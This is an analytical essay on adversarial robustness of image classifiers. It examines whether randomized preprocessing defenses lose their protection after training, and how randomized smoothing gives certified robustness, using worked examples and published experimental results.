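The opposite signs in Lemmas 2 and 3 are no coincidence. At ε = 1, the attacker moves the mean of each class to zero. The altered inputs of both classes then follow the same distribution, N(0, 1), and x no longer carries any information about the label. Putting ε = 1 into the formula gives

accuracy under attack = ½ [ Φ((k − 1)/s) + Φ((1 − k)/s) ] = ½,

because Φ(z) + Φ(−z) always equals 1. The result is exactly 50% for every threshold and every amount of noise. It follows that

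conditional robust accuracy = 1 / (2 × clean accuracy).

Lemma 2 is therefore Lemma 3 in another form. When training raises clean accuracy from 71.1% to 76.0%, the classifier labels as many attacked inputs correctly as before, and only the denominator, clean accuracy, grows. A defender facing this attacker loses nothing by training and voting, and gains 13 points of clean accuracy.

The measure can also be high for inaccurate defenses. A classifier that always answers +1 has 50% accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack. The attacker cannot change any of its answers, so its conditional robust accuracy is 100%. Heavy noise has nearly the same effect. With σ = 10 and a trained threshold, clean accuracy is only 54.0%, but conditional robust accuracy is 92.7%.

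The calculation fits Gao and colleagues' view that the apparent robustness results from errors. It also limits what the theorem can support, because a defender who recovers accuracy in this example loses a high score on one measure but doesn't lose any actual protection.

The strict decrease also depends on Gao and colleagues' formula applying the same draw of θ before and after the attack. A deployed defense would draw θ again for each prediction, so an input classified correctly because of a lucky draw might be misclassified on the next. With independent draws, the trained defense has a conditional robust accuracy of 58.3% at σ = ε = 1, slightly below the undefended classifier's 59.4%. Voting would then raise both clean accuracy and conditional robust accuracy. The untrained defense would still score highest, at 64.2%.

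### Attackers with more or less room

Every classifier of this form has 50% accuracy under attack at ε = 1, so that case doesn't show how noise affects this accuracy. The same formulas give different results for a weaker and a stronger attacker, with σ still at 1.

| Accuracy under attack | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| undefended, or trained and voted | 69.1% | 50% | 30.9% |
| noise, trained (k = 1) | 63.8% | 50% | 36.2% |
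| noise, untrained (k = 0) | 60.9% | 50% | 39.1% |

At ε = 0.5, the undefended classifier labels 69.1% of attacked inputs correctly, and the noise from the untrained defense lowers this by 8 percentage points. Training and voting then recover both this loss and the lost clean accuracy. Invariance and accuracy under attack rise together here, so there is no tradeoff between them.

The order is reversed for conditional robust accuracy, which at ε = 0.5 is 85.7% for the untrained defense, 83.9% for the trained one and 82.2% with no defense. The theorem's pattern therefore still holds for the measure it uses, even though the untrained defense gets the fewest attacked inputs right.

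The formula for the trained defense explains why the effect of noise changes sign. With k = 1, accuracy under attack is

Φ((1 − ε)/√(1 + σ²)).

More noise increases the denominator, which moves the fraction closer to zero and the accuracy closer to 50%. Noise therefore lowers accuracy if the attacker is weak enough to leave it above 50%, and raises accuracy if the attacker has driven it below 50%.

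Two earlier results show that the loss at ε = 0.5 does not come from choosing the wrong kind of noise. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve under attack for two equally common classes with normal distributions. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) identifies the best classifier under attack, including for classes of unequal size. Both count errors over all inputs, including those misclassified before the attack. Applied to this task, their results make sgn(x) the best possible classifier under attack for every ε below 1. It is also the best on clean inputs, so the defender has no reason to change it.

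The reasoning also covers random classifiers. An attacker can ignore the classifier and always move inputs labelled +1 left by ε and inputs labelled −1 right by ε. The altered classes then follow N(1 − ε, 1) and N(−(1 − ε), 1). No rule, deterministic or random, can separate these classes with accuracy above Φ(1 − ε). The undefended classifier already reaches this limit, which is 69.1% at ε = 0.5. Bhagoji and colleagues use a fixed shift of this kind in their proof.

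The attacker reduces the effective distance between the classes, and Dobriban and colleagues observe that this effect can be interpreted as added noise. A defense that adds more noise makes the classes even harder to tell apart.

At ε = 1.5 the tradeoff does appear in accuracy under attack. The untrained defense classifies 39.1% of attacked inputs correctly, and training and voting lower this to 30.9%. But always answering +1 would get 50%. Dobriban and colleagues note that nontrivial classification is impossible once ε reaches the distance from a class mean to the midpoint, which is 1 here. The defense helps only because the undefended classifier does worse than chance and noise brings its answers closer to random guesses.

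I also doubt that ε = 1.5 describes an adversarial example. The attacker can move a typical input labelled +1 from x = 1 to −0.5, where a clean input is 2.7 times as likely to be labelled −1 as +1, so any sensible observer would choose −1. Attacks on photographs use perturbations too small to change the right answer. The example therefore produces a real tradeoff only in the range of ε that least resembles those attacks.

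### A fixed push and a random one

The noise in the example has a mean of 1, so the defense combines a fixed shift of 1 with random variation around it. With σ = 0 and k = 0, the defense adds 1 to every input. At ε = 1, this deterministic defense has 73.9% clean accuracy and 67.7% conditional robust accuracy. The random part alone gives 76.0% and 65.8%, the same as the trained defense. A fixed shift thus produces a slightly larger apparent gain than randomness does.

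In the example, training moves the threshold from 0 to 1, which exactly cancels the noise's mean but leaves its random variation unchanged. If the noise had a mean of zero, the best threshold would already be 0 and training would change nothing. But zero-mean Gaussian noise is the usual choice for images, and training a network on noisy images can change its behaviour greatly. The network may learn to rely on large shapes and ignore fine texture, which the classifier in the example cannot do because its input is a single number. "Trained invariance" in the theorem is therefore a limited model of what happens when a defender retrains a network.

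The distinction matters in practice when one class is more common than the other. Dobriban and colleagues consider the same two bell curves with only 20% of inputs labelled +1. The most accurate threshold is then 0.69 on clean inputs and 1.39 against an attacker with ε = 0.5. Their formula for the error rate implies that moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 raises accuracy under attack from 79.2% to 81.4% and lowers clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.3%. A preprocessing step that subtracts 0.69 from every input would have the same effect without changing the classifier, and retraining for clean accuracy would undo it. Recovering clean accuracy therefore reduces protection in this variant, unlike at ε = 0.5 with equal classes. However, the protection comes entirely from the fixed shift, so a designer could obtain it without randomness.

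### One straight boundary

The return to F after voting also comes from the choice of example. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a more general version for classifiers that split the input space in two with a flat boundary. In any number of dimensions, adding zero-mean Gaussian noise of any strength and taking the majority vote gives the same predictions as the original classifier, because more than half of an input's noisy copies fall on its own side of the boundary.

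The same work shows that its method can guarantee the label of such a classifier within a radius equal to the distance from the input to the boundary. In the one-dimensional task, an input at 1.7 has a guaranteed radius of 1.7 for every σ. Voting does not change this radius. The guarantee describes robustness that the original classifier already had, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' view that randomized smoothing certifies existing robustness.

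But a neural network's boundary is not flat. Suppose a classifier returns the wrong label in a thin sliver of the input space surrounded by correctly labelled points. Most noisy copies of an input in the sliver will land outside it, so the vote can correct the mistake. This is how randomized smoothing can improve on the network it starts from. The theorem does not cover this case, because a flat boundary or a single threshold on a line cannot create such slivers.

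The example also cannot represent a defense that treats attacked inputs differently from clean ones, because an attacked input at −0.4 and a clean one at −0.4 are the same number. If their labels differ, a defense that corrects the classifier on the first makes the classifier wrong on the second. This ties agreement on clean inputs to agreement on altered ones, a link that the general argument has to assume. In images, which have far more dimensions, an adversarial pattern may leave traces that clean photographs lack.

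*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* nonetheless applies the example to diffusion purification. It matches the first step of purification, adding noise, to the untrained defense and the second step, removing noise, to trained invariance. This comparison leaves out denoisers that remove the attacker's perturbation, because the example's inputs are points on a line, and nothing about a point shows whether it has been altered.

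The example is also unusual because, for ε below 1, its undefended classifier is already as robust as any classifier can be, so no defense could improve its accuracy under attack. Undefended image networks, by contrast, have accuracy near zero under attacks that people can hardly see. Bhagoji and colleagues found that even networks trained for robustness had higher error rates than the theoretical minimum on three image collections. The gap widened as the attacker's limit grew, most markedly on CIFAR-10.

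## Experiments before and after training on the transformed inputs

A defense can help more in image networks than in the one-dimensional example. Gao and colleagues tested whether that help remains after training on the transformed inputs. They first examined how much randomness the existing defenses contained, then measured how training affected those with enough of it.

### Attacks without averaging

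After Athalye and colleagues broke the 2017 defenses, evaluators began to treat EOT as a standard part of attacks on randomized defenses. Gao and colleagues tested whether it was necessary by repeating five published attacks without it. They kept the original code, set the number of random draws per step to one, and adjusted only the number of steps and the step size.

| Defense | Gradient computations with EOT | Success | Gradient computations without EOT | Success |
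|---|---|---|---|---|
| random crops | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| random rescaling | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| random removal of neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| discontinuous activation | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| noise-based detector | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Xie and colleagues had relied on the number of possible patterns to make random rescaling an effective defense, but an attack of 200 steps, each using a single random pattern, succeeded every time.

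Plain PGD can do this because the defense makes a new random draw at every step. If the steps are small, the image hardly changes between steps, so ten steps collect gradients from ten draws at nearly the same image. Each pixel drifts in the direction given by most of the draws, much as it would if the attacker had averaged the ten gradients first. The attacker has to adjust the step size for this to work. Against random crops, Gao and colleagues made it 100 times smaller than in the original attack. In the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, small steps without EOT and larger steps with EOT lowered the accuracy of the discontinuous activation defense at almost the same rate per gradient computation.

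Gao and colleagues conclude that most stochastic defenses have too little randomness to stop even standard attacks. However, only two of the five defenses, random crops and random rescaling, are stochastic preprocessing defenses. Random removal of neurons happens inside the network, and the detector uses noise to decide whether an image looks suspicious. The discontinuous activation defense is deterministic. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes gradients unreliable, so the original attack averaged gradients at many random points near the image.

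Random rotation gave a similar result. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with no extra training on rotated images. One attack took 10 steps with five draws each, and the other took 50 steps with one draw each, so it did not use EOT. Both succeeded on 100% of images when untargeted and on 99.0% when targeted. These rates are too close to the maximum to show which attack is better, but they show that 50 gradient computations are enough without EOT. The defense failed even though the network had not been trained to be invariant to rotation, so avoiding such training is not sufficient for this kind of protection, though it may be necessary.

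EOT became useful once the noise was much heavier. Gao and colleagues tested this on ImageNet networks already trained on images with Gaussian noise. These had 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 and 57% at σ = 0.5, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50 without noise. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is 16 times the attacker's limit of 8/255. Using 1,000 gradient computations each, a targeted attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, and one with 1,000 steps and a single draw per step on 34.8%. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is probably real but modest. At σ = 0.25, plain PGD still performed well if it ran for more steps.

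The defenses random enough to obstruct a standard attack are also the ones that depend on training the network to be invariant to their noise, because noise this heavy severely reduces the accuracy of a network that wasn't trained on it.

### The same attack on both networks

The main tradeoff experiments used Imagenette and a ResNet-34 network that labelled 96.9% of the test images correctly without a defense. Gao and colleagues then continued training the network for 30 passes through images transformed by the defense. They attacked the defended network before and after this further training, using the same defense and the same attack each time.

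The attack was AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It took 200 steps with ε at 8/255 and used BPDA where necessary, but not EOT. Every prediction was a majority vote over 500 draws. The success rate of an untargeted attack again covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. For a targeted attack, it covers every image that did not already have the target label, including those the classifier got wrong.

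One set of experiments used six of BaRT's 25 transformations. These add a randomly chosen type of noise, blur the image in two ways, swirl it, round its pixel values, and delete a random part of its frequency content. Gao and colleagues started with one transformation and added the others one at a time, each time applying all the transformations included so far in random order.

Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the success rate of both targeted and untargeted attacks rose to nearly 100%. The attack was fairly weak, with only 200 gradient computations and no averaging. This makes the result for the fine-tuned network more convincing, because a stronger attack would succeed at least as often.

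Gao and colleagues describe the change as an increase in invariance, but they plot clean accuracy. The two are closely related, since accurate classifiers must agree on most clean images. The undefended network is 96.9% accurate and the defended network is at least 90% accurate, so they agree on at least 86.9% of clean images.

They also attacked the network at several points during fine-tuning. According to the appendix, robustness had already dropped significantly before the network recovered most of its accuracy, so stopping fine-tuning early does not avoid the tradeoff for these transformations.

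The other set of experiments added Gaussian noise, with σ from 0.10 to 0.50. Before fine-tuning, a targeted attack almost never succeeded at σ = 0.3 or above. Fine-tuning improved clean accuracy but also made the attack succeed much more often. Both sets of experiments support the tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues call the fine-tuned BaRT defense "nearly ineffective" and the fine-tuned noise defense only "less effective".

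### The CIFAR-10 results

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 gives exact figures for Gaussian noise. It used ResNet-110, a 110-layer network, and a stronger attack than the Imagenette experiments did. The attack took 100 steps with 20 draws per step, or 2,000 gradient computations, and ε was again 8/255. The attack was targeted, always at the last of the ten classes. The appendix reports the following results.

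| | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before training on noise | 23.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Clean accuracy after training on noise | 83.6% | 77.9% | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| Attack success before training on noise | 52.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success after training on noise | 63.1% | 29.5% | 18.1% | 12.3% |

Training raises both clean accuracy and attack success at every noise level. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy rises from 14.7% to 77.9% and attack success from 1.1% to 29.5%. Gao and colleagues interpret this as the same tradeoff they found on Imagenette.

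The figures from before training are a poor baseline, however. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. Before training on the transformed inputs, the network scores 10.1% at σ = 1.00, so its labels are almost unrelated to what the images show. Even replacing the image with a real one of the target class would probably fail as an attack, so zero attack success here is not evidence of robustness. An attacker can only exploit the network's ability to recognise the target class once it has that ability, so some increase in attack success after training is inevitable.

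The untrained network's accuracy is well above chance only at σ = 0.12, so that setting provides the most meaningful baseline. The attack already succeeded on 52.1% of images there before training. Training raised attack success by 11 percentage points, the smallest increase among the settings compared, and raised clean accuracy by 60 points.

The choice of measure matters here, as it did in the one-dimensional example. A defender wants images that the network labels correctly and that the attacker cannot move to the target label. Before training, the share of such images cannot exceed clean accuracy, so at σ = 0.25 it is at most 14.7%. After training, it is at least clean accuracy minus attack success, or 77.9 − 29.5 = 48.4%. At σ = 0.50, the share is at most 12.3% before training and at least 53.0% after, and at σ = 1.00 it is at most 10.1% before and at least 44.4% after. At σ = 0.12 the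 bounds overlap, with at most 23.4% before and at least 20.5% after. For a defender facing this particular attack, the trained network is therefore the better choice at the three higher noise levels.

This measure makes the defense look more robust than accuracy under attack would, because an image that isn't given the target label may still be given another wrong one. An untargeted attack would succeed on more images. But the ceilings for the untrained network hold for any attacker who can leave an image unchanged.

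### Why heavier noise still helps after training

In the last row of the table, the attack's success rate falls from 63.1% at σ = 0.12 to 12.3% at σ = 1.00. This drop is harder to explain if training simply restores the undefended classifier, because the attack should then succeed about equally often at every noise level.

Gao and colleagues describe a similar trend in their Imagenette results as a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. Their argument is about the gap between the networks before and after training at a given noise level. Incomplete invariance could explain part of the trend on CIFAR-10, since clean accuracy after training falls from 83.6% to 56.7% as the noise increases. But attack success initially falls much more than clean accuracy, by 33.6 points compared with 5.7 between σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25.

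The attack may also become less effective as the noise increases. More noise makes each gradient less reliable, so 20 draws per step may be enough at σ = 0.12 but too few at σ = 1.00. This is plausible because averaging clearly helped on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. If the attack does weaken, some of the apparent robustness after training would be gradient masking.

Another possible explanation is that the noise-trained networks really are harder to fool, as the theory of randomized smoothing suggests they can be. To help separate these explanations, one could increase the number of draws and steps until the attack's success rate stops rising, and also attack the noise-trained network with the noise switched off at prediction time. The CIFAR-10 tables show that training weakens the obstruction the noise creates, but they include neither measurement, so they don't show how much real protection remains.

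### Limits of the experiments

Gao and colleagues did not have the computing resources to test the full BaRT defense on ImageNet, so they tested a subset of it. Fine-tuning with six transformations took three hours, compared with 15 minutes for Gaussian noise. They think their results are reasonably likely to carry over to the full defense, and point out that Sitawarin and colleagues also used a subset of BaRT.

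The smaller version is also less random because it always applies the same six transformations and varies only their order and settings, whereas the original BaRT picks different transformations for each image. Six transformations have 720 possible orders, while an ordered choice of ten from 25 has about 12 trillion possibilities. These counts are a poor guide to how hard a defense is to attack, as random rescaling showed, but the difference means that the experiment did not test the full defense.

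The Imagenette experiments leave out EOT. The appendix gives three reasons: EOT takes a lot of compute, plain PGD had already worked against stochastic defenses, and the aim was to compare two networks under the same attack. The omission hardly matters for the fine-tuned BaRT defense, because the attack succeeded anyway. It matters more for heavy Gaussian noise, because training on noise also smooths a network's gradients, so plain PGD could improve after training even if the number of adversarial examples within the limit has not changed. The CIFAR-10 experiment reduces this concern by using 20 draws per step, but its networks are mostly close to chance accuracy before training on the transformed inputs.

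The attacks also used no random restarts, so they tried only one starting point for each image. This again makes low success rates less informative than high ones.

### What a fair test should report

These problems suggest that an evaluation of a randomized defense should measure the effects of training and random preprocessing separately. It should test the original and retrained networks, each with and without the transformation at prediction time, and report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for all four cases. Comparing the two networks without the transformation isolates the effect of training, and switching the transformation on and off for the retrained network isolates the effect of preprocessing. The CIFAR-10 tables cover only the two cases with the transformation on.

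The evaluator has to compute the attack through the defense, and should keep adding random draws of the transformation and attack steps until accuracy stops falling. Gao and colleagues recommend tuning standard attacks before trying more complicated ones, because this identifies the weakest attack that breaks the defense. Perturbations computed on an unrelated network are also worth trying, because a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one is a symptom of gradient masking.

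Recent work meets these standards unevenly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested random preprocessing on a network that outlines thyroid nodules in ultrasound scans. The defense makes five randomly rescaled and blurred copies of a scan and averages the network's outputs for them. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with a radiologist's outline to 1 for a perfect match.

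The defense hardly changed the Dice score on clean inputs, which was 0.760 without it and 0.758 with it. An attack that added speckle noise near the edge of the nodule lowered the score to 0.47, and random preprocessing raised it to 0.55. But the attacker had computed the perturbations once, against the undefended network. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge that an attack designed for the defense could be more effective. The result shows that the preprocessing disrupts perturbations made for the undefended network, which is a much weaker property than robustness to a white-box attacker.

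The study also tested a defense without randomness, a fixed blur followed by a fixed median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Under the same attack, this defense raised the score to 0.57, compared with 0.55 for the random defense. With only 31 test images, that difference is too small to rank the two, but the random defense showed no advantage. Against another attack, which altered the image's frequency content, neither defense produced a statistically significant improvement.

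In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) ran their attacks through their defense, which adds Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.18 and then applies a bilateral filter to smooth the image while keeping its edges sharp. They trained each network with the same preprocessing it used at prediction time. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an ordinary network at ε = 0.03.

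| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Under attack: 10 steps, no averaging | Under attack: 50 steps, two draws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The stronger attack roughly halves the accuracy of both noise defenses. It uses both more steps and averaging, so the table does not separate their effects. Two draws per step is very few, and the attack uses 100 gradient computations, compared with 2,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Gao and colleagues, which covered a range of noise levels including this one. The 18.9% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the defense's accuracy under attack.

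A smaller test by Stalder and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the tradeoff. On ten ImageNet classes, with ε at about 4/255, a network trained and tested with noise had 87.4% clean accuracy, compared with 87.9% for the ordinary network. Under the attack with two draws per step, it classified 36.1% of images correctly, compared with 11.5% for the ordinary network. If recovering clean accuracy always removed the protection, this gain should have been much smaller. A stronger attack might reduce the gain, and because the comparison changes training and preprocessing together, the gain could come from the training alone.

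The same uncertainty affects their results for adversarially trained networks. One such network had 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The preprocessor raised this to 68.6%, but accuracy was only 63.7% under the version of AutoAttack that uses EOT, so more than two thirds of the apparent gain depended on the weaker attack. A preprocessor with more filtering kept more of its gain, with 67.2% accuracy under the EOT attack.

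Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack that omits the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone. Its results indicate that some of the apparent gain against large perturbations probably came from gradient masking by the filter, although the preprocessor still improved accuracy under this attack.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar small changes to the image but does not choose them at random. It shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to a limit in each direction, then realigns the network's internal features and averages them. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.9%. Accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack rose from 46.4% to 55.2%, but it was 52.4% when the attack went through all the shifted copies.

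About six of the nine points gained remained under an attack that took the whole defense into account. Because the defense is not random, the attacker could compute its gradient without estimating an average. The defense required no retraining, so the original network is the right comparison. The result suggests that averaging over transformed copies can provide a modest gain with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and that this gain need not depend on unpredictability. However, Lao and colleagues do not report results for AutoAttack, the strongest attack in their ordinary tests, when the attacker takes the defense into account.

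They also count the attack's memory use as an advantage of the defense, because on a larger network the attack needs about 10.6 GB for a single image. That would just fit on the 11 GB graphics cards that Gao and colleagues used in 2022.

Averaging over more draws does not guarantee a strong attack either. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) describes a network whose internal units start in random states and then influence one another over several steps. The randomness is inside the network rather than in a preprocessing step, but evaluators face the same problem. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.8% on clean inputs and 76.6% under a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 draws per step.

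Habibi and colleagues then tried perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, without access to the randomized network. Accuracy fell further, to 70.6%, so the 76.6% figure overstates the network's robustness. They acknowledge that their main figure is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it.

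## Randomized smoothing, a stable classifier that is still more robust

Experiments give only an upper limit on a defense's robustness, because a better attack may succeed where others failed. Randomized smoothing also provides a lower limit, a distance within which no perturbation can change the label. It is relevant to Gao and colleagues' argument because it adds noise to a classifier's input and then removes the resulting instability with a majority vote. If their argument held in general, the stable classifier would be as easy to attack as the original.

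### The certified radius

The smoothed classifier g returns the label that the base classifier F is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input:

g(x) = the label c for which Pr[F(x + η) = c] is largest.

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every pixel value. A defender estimates g by voting over many noisy copies. With unlimited votes, g always gives the same image the same label. Hill and colleagues argued that evaluators should test any stochastic defense in this averaged form, with enough draws to approximate it well.

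In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far an attacker must move an image before g can change its label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label among the noisy copies and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every altered image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

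R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.841) is 1. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.5, R is 0.13 when the classifier assigns 60% of the noisy copies to the top class, 0.64 at 90% and 1.16 at 99%.

The proof starts from the cloud of noisy copies around x. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud, but after a small move the old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so F sees many of the same images. The defender knows only that F gives label A to a share p_A of the old cloud. In the worst case, F gives label B to the remaining share exactly where this does the most damage, which is where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For Gaussian noise, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ. The worst possible F therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with label B beyond it. (The Neyman–Pearson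 lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, makes this step exact.) With this F, the share of label A in the new cloud is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. Label A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The theorem holds for any F, including a neural network of any size. No formula can guarantee a larger radius without more information about F. For every perturbation longer than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its label.

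Gao and colleagues' strict definition of invariance requires F(x + θ) = F(x) for every possible θ. Gaussian noise can take any value, however large, so an F that met this definition would have to give every image the same label. Their exact proof that an invariant defense is as easy to fool as F therefore never applies to a useful classifier with Gaussian noise. The stability has to come from the vote, which can be perfectly stable even if 10% or 40% of the draws give a different label.

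### A strip of wrong labels

A one-dimensional example shows how voting can make a classifier harder to fool. The true label is +1 for inputs above 0 and −1 for inputs below 0. F is correct except between 1.0 and 1.1, where it returns −1. An attacker who can move the input by up to 0.1 can make F misclassify an input at 0.95 by moving it to 1.05.

If the defender smooths F with σ = 0.5, the strip is narrow compared with the noise, so only about 8% of the noisy copies of 1.05 land in it. Another 2% land below 0. The remaining 90% receive the label +1, so the vote returns the right answer. At 0.95, 89.3% of the copies receive the label +1, which gives a certified radius of about 0.62, although F's label changes only 0.05 away from that point.

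The true radius is larger. The smoothed classifier returns +1 for every input above about 0.01, so an attacker would have to move the input 0.95 by about 0.94 to change its label. The certified radius is smaller because it has to hold for any F that produces an 89.3% vote. Cohen and colleagues show that the gap can be much wider, using a classifier that returns −1 in a band around 0 and +1 everywhere else. If σ is 1 and the band runs from −0.61 to 0.61, then 54% of the noisy copies of 0 receive the label +1, and the certified radius at 0 is only 0.1. Every other input has a smaller share of its noisy copies in the band, so the smoothed classifier returns +1 everywhere and no perturbation can change its label.

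To compare F with its smoothed version over many inputs, suppose the inputs follow the two bell curves from Gao and colleagues' example, centred on −1 and 1, but the true label is always the sign of the input.

| | F | Smoothed, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.1 | 88.5% | 95.2% |

Smoothing improves both figures. The two classifiers disagree on only 2.5% of clean inputs but on about 60% of the altered inputs that fool F. Premise 3 of the dilemma, that agreement on clean inputs carries over to altered ones, fails here with no loss of clean accuracy.

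The example involves no training, so the vote accounts for all of the gain. In Gao and colleagues' example, the vote returned the undefended classifier because a single threshold has no strip to remove. Smoothing would add errors if F classified the strip correctly, since a vote removes thin regions whether or not they are mistakes. It can help an image network only to the extent that the network's adversarial examples lie in such regions.

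Experiments suggest that many smoothed classifiers are more robust than undefended ones. Cohen and colleagues attacked undefended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with DeepFool and compared their accuracy under attack with the certified accuracy of smoothed networks of the same design. The smoothed networks did substantially better, even though certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. However, the smoothed networks had also been trained on noisy images, so the vote over noisy copies may not account for all of the improvement.

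### Noise that hides the perturbation

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, derived a guarantee that does not need a vote. They compare the noisy copies of a clean image with those of an altered one by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of ℓ2 length α, this distance is

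2Φ(α/2σ) − 1.

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, states that processing can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. Classification is a form of processing. Whatever network follows the noise, the perturbation can therefore change the probability of any label by at most this distance. For a classifier that uses a single draw of noise, it follows that

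accuracy under attack ≥ clean accuracy − [2Φ(α/2σ) − 1].

When σ is 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and one of length 0.5 can lower it by at most 38. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report networks with more than 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against perturbations of length up to 0.5.

The same reasoning applies to voting, where the top label still wins if its lead over the runner-up is at least twice the total variation distance. For the input at 0.95 in the strip example, this guarantees a radius of 0.51, compared with 0.62 from Cohen and colleagues' formula, which uses more information about the shape of Gaussian noise.

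The inequality also helps explain why random rotation and random rescaling failed while Gaussian noise offers a guarantee. A rotation turns the attacker's perturbation along with the image. If no rotated version of the altered image matches a rotated version of the original, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound gives no guarantee. The same applies to random rescaling, however many patterns it has. Under Gaussian noise, however, any noisy image could have come from either the clean image or the altered one, so the distance is always below 1.

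Diffusion purification would add no robustness if its denoiser returned exactly the image that entered the defense, perturbation included. After Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 is added, no denoiser can reliably recover a perturbation of length 0.1. Even an observer given the clean and perturbed images, each equally likely to be the input, could identify the right one only 54% of the time. Larger perturbations are easier to recover, so the guarantee weakens as the attacker's limit grows.

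### Accuracy from training

A network that ignores the image and chooses labels at random also satisfies Pinot and colleagues' bound. They acknowledge that such a classifier is very robust and completely inaccurate, and that their result controls the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness without removing it. The noise limits the damage an attack can do, but the network still has to classify images accurately.

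An ordinary network can rarely classify noisy copies of an image correctly. Cohen and colleagues explain that in an image with many pixels, the noisy copies lie far from the clean original, so they are unlike the training data of a network trained only on clean images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the poor performance of smoothed classifiers to base classifiers that cannot handle the noise. The usual remedy is to train on noisy images, which Gao and colleagues identify as the source of the defense's weakness.

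Training, however, strengthens the guarantees. With σ fixed, each percentage point of accuracy that a network gains on noisy images adds a point to the accuracy under attack that Pinot and colleagues guarantee. Training also tends to raise p_A, and with it the certified radius. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) likewise describes stronger certificates for networks whose predictions are more consistent under Gaussian noise.

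*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows how much noise training matters for an earlier smoothing method, which uses uniform noise to certify against ℓ1 perturbations. The size of an ℓ1 perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. On CIFAR-10, the method certified 10.2% of images at a radius of 0.5 without noise training, about the accuracy of guessing, and 69.8% with it.

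The same rule holds in Gao and colleagues' one-dimensional example. At σ = ε = 1, training the defended classifier raises the minimum that Pinot and colleagues' bound guarantees from 32.8% to 37.7%. The same training lowers conditional robust accuracy, because that measure divides by clean accuracy.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Larger radii require more noise, and noise hides the content of the image as well as the perturbation. Cohen and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, which is about 76% accurate without noise. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The table gives the best noise level for each radius.

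| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Best σ | Clean accuracy at that σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.25 | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.50 | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0.50 | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 1.00 | 44% |

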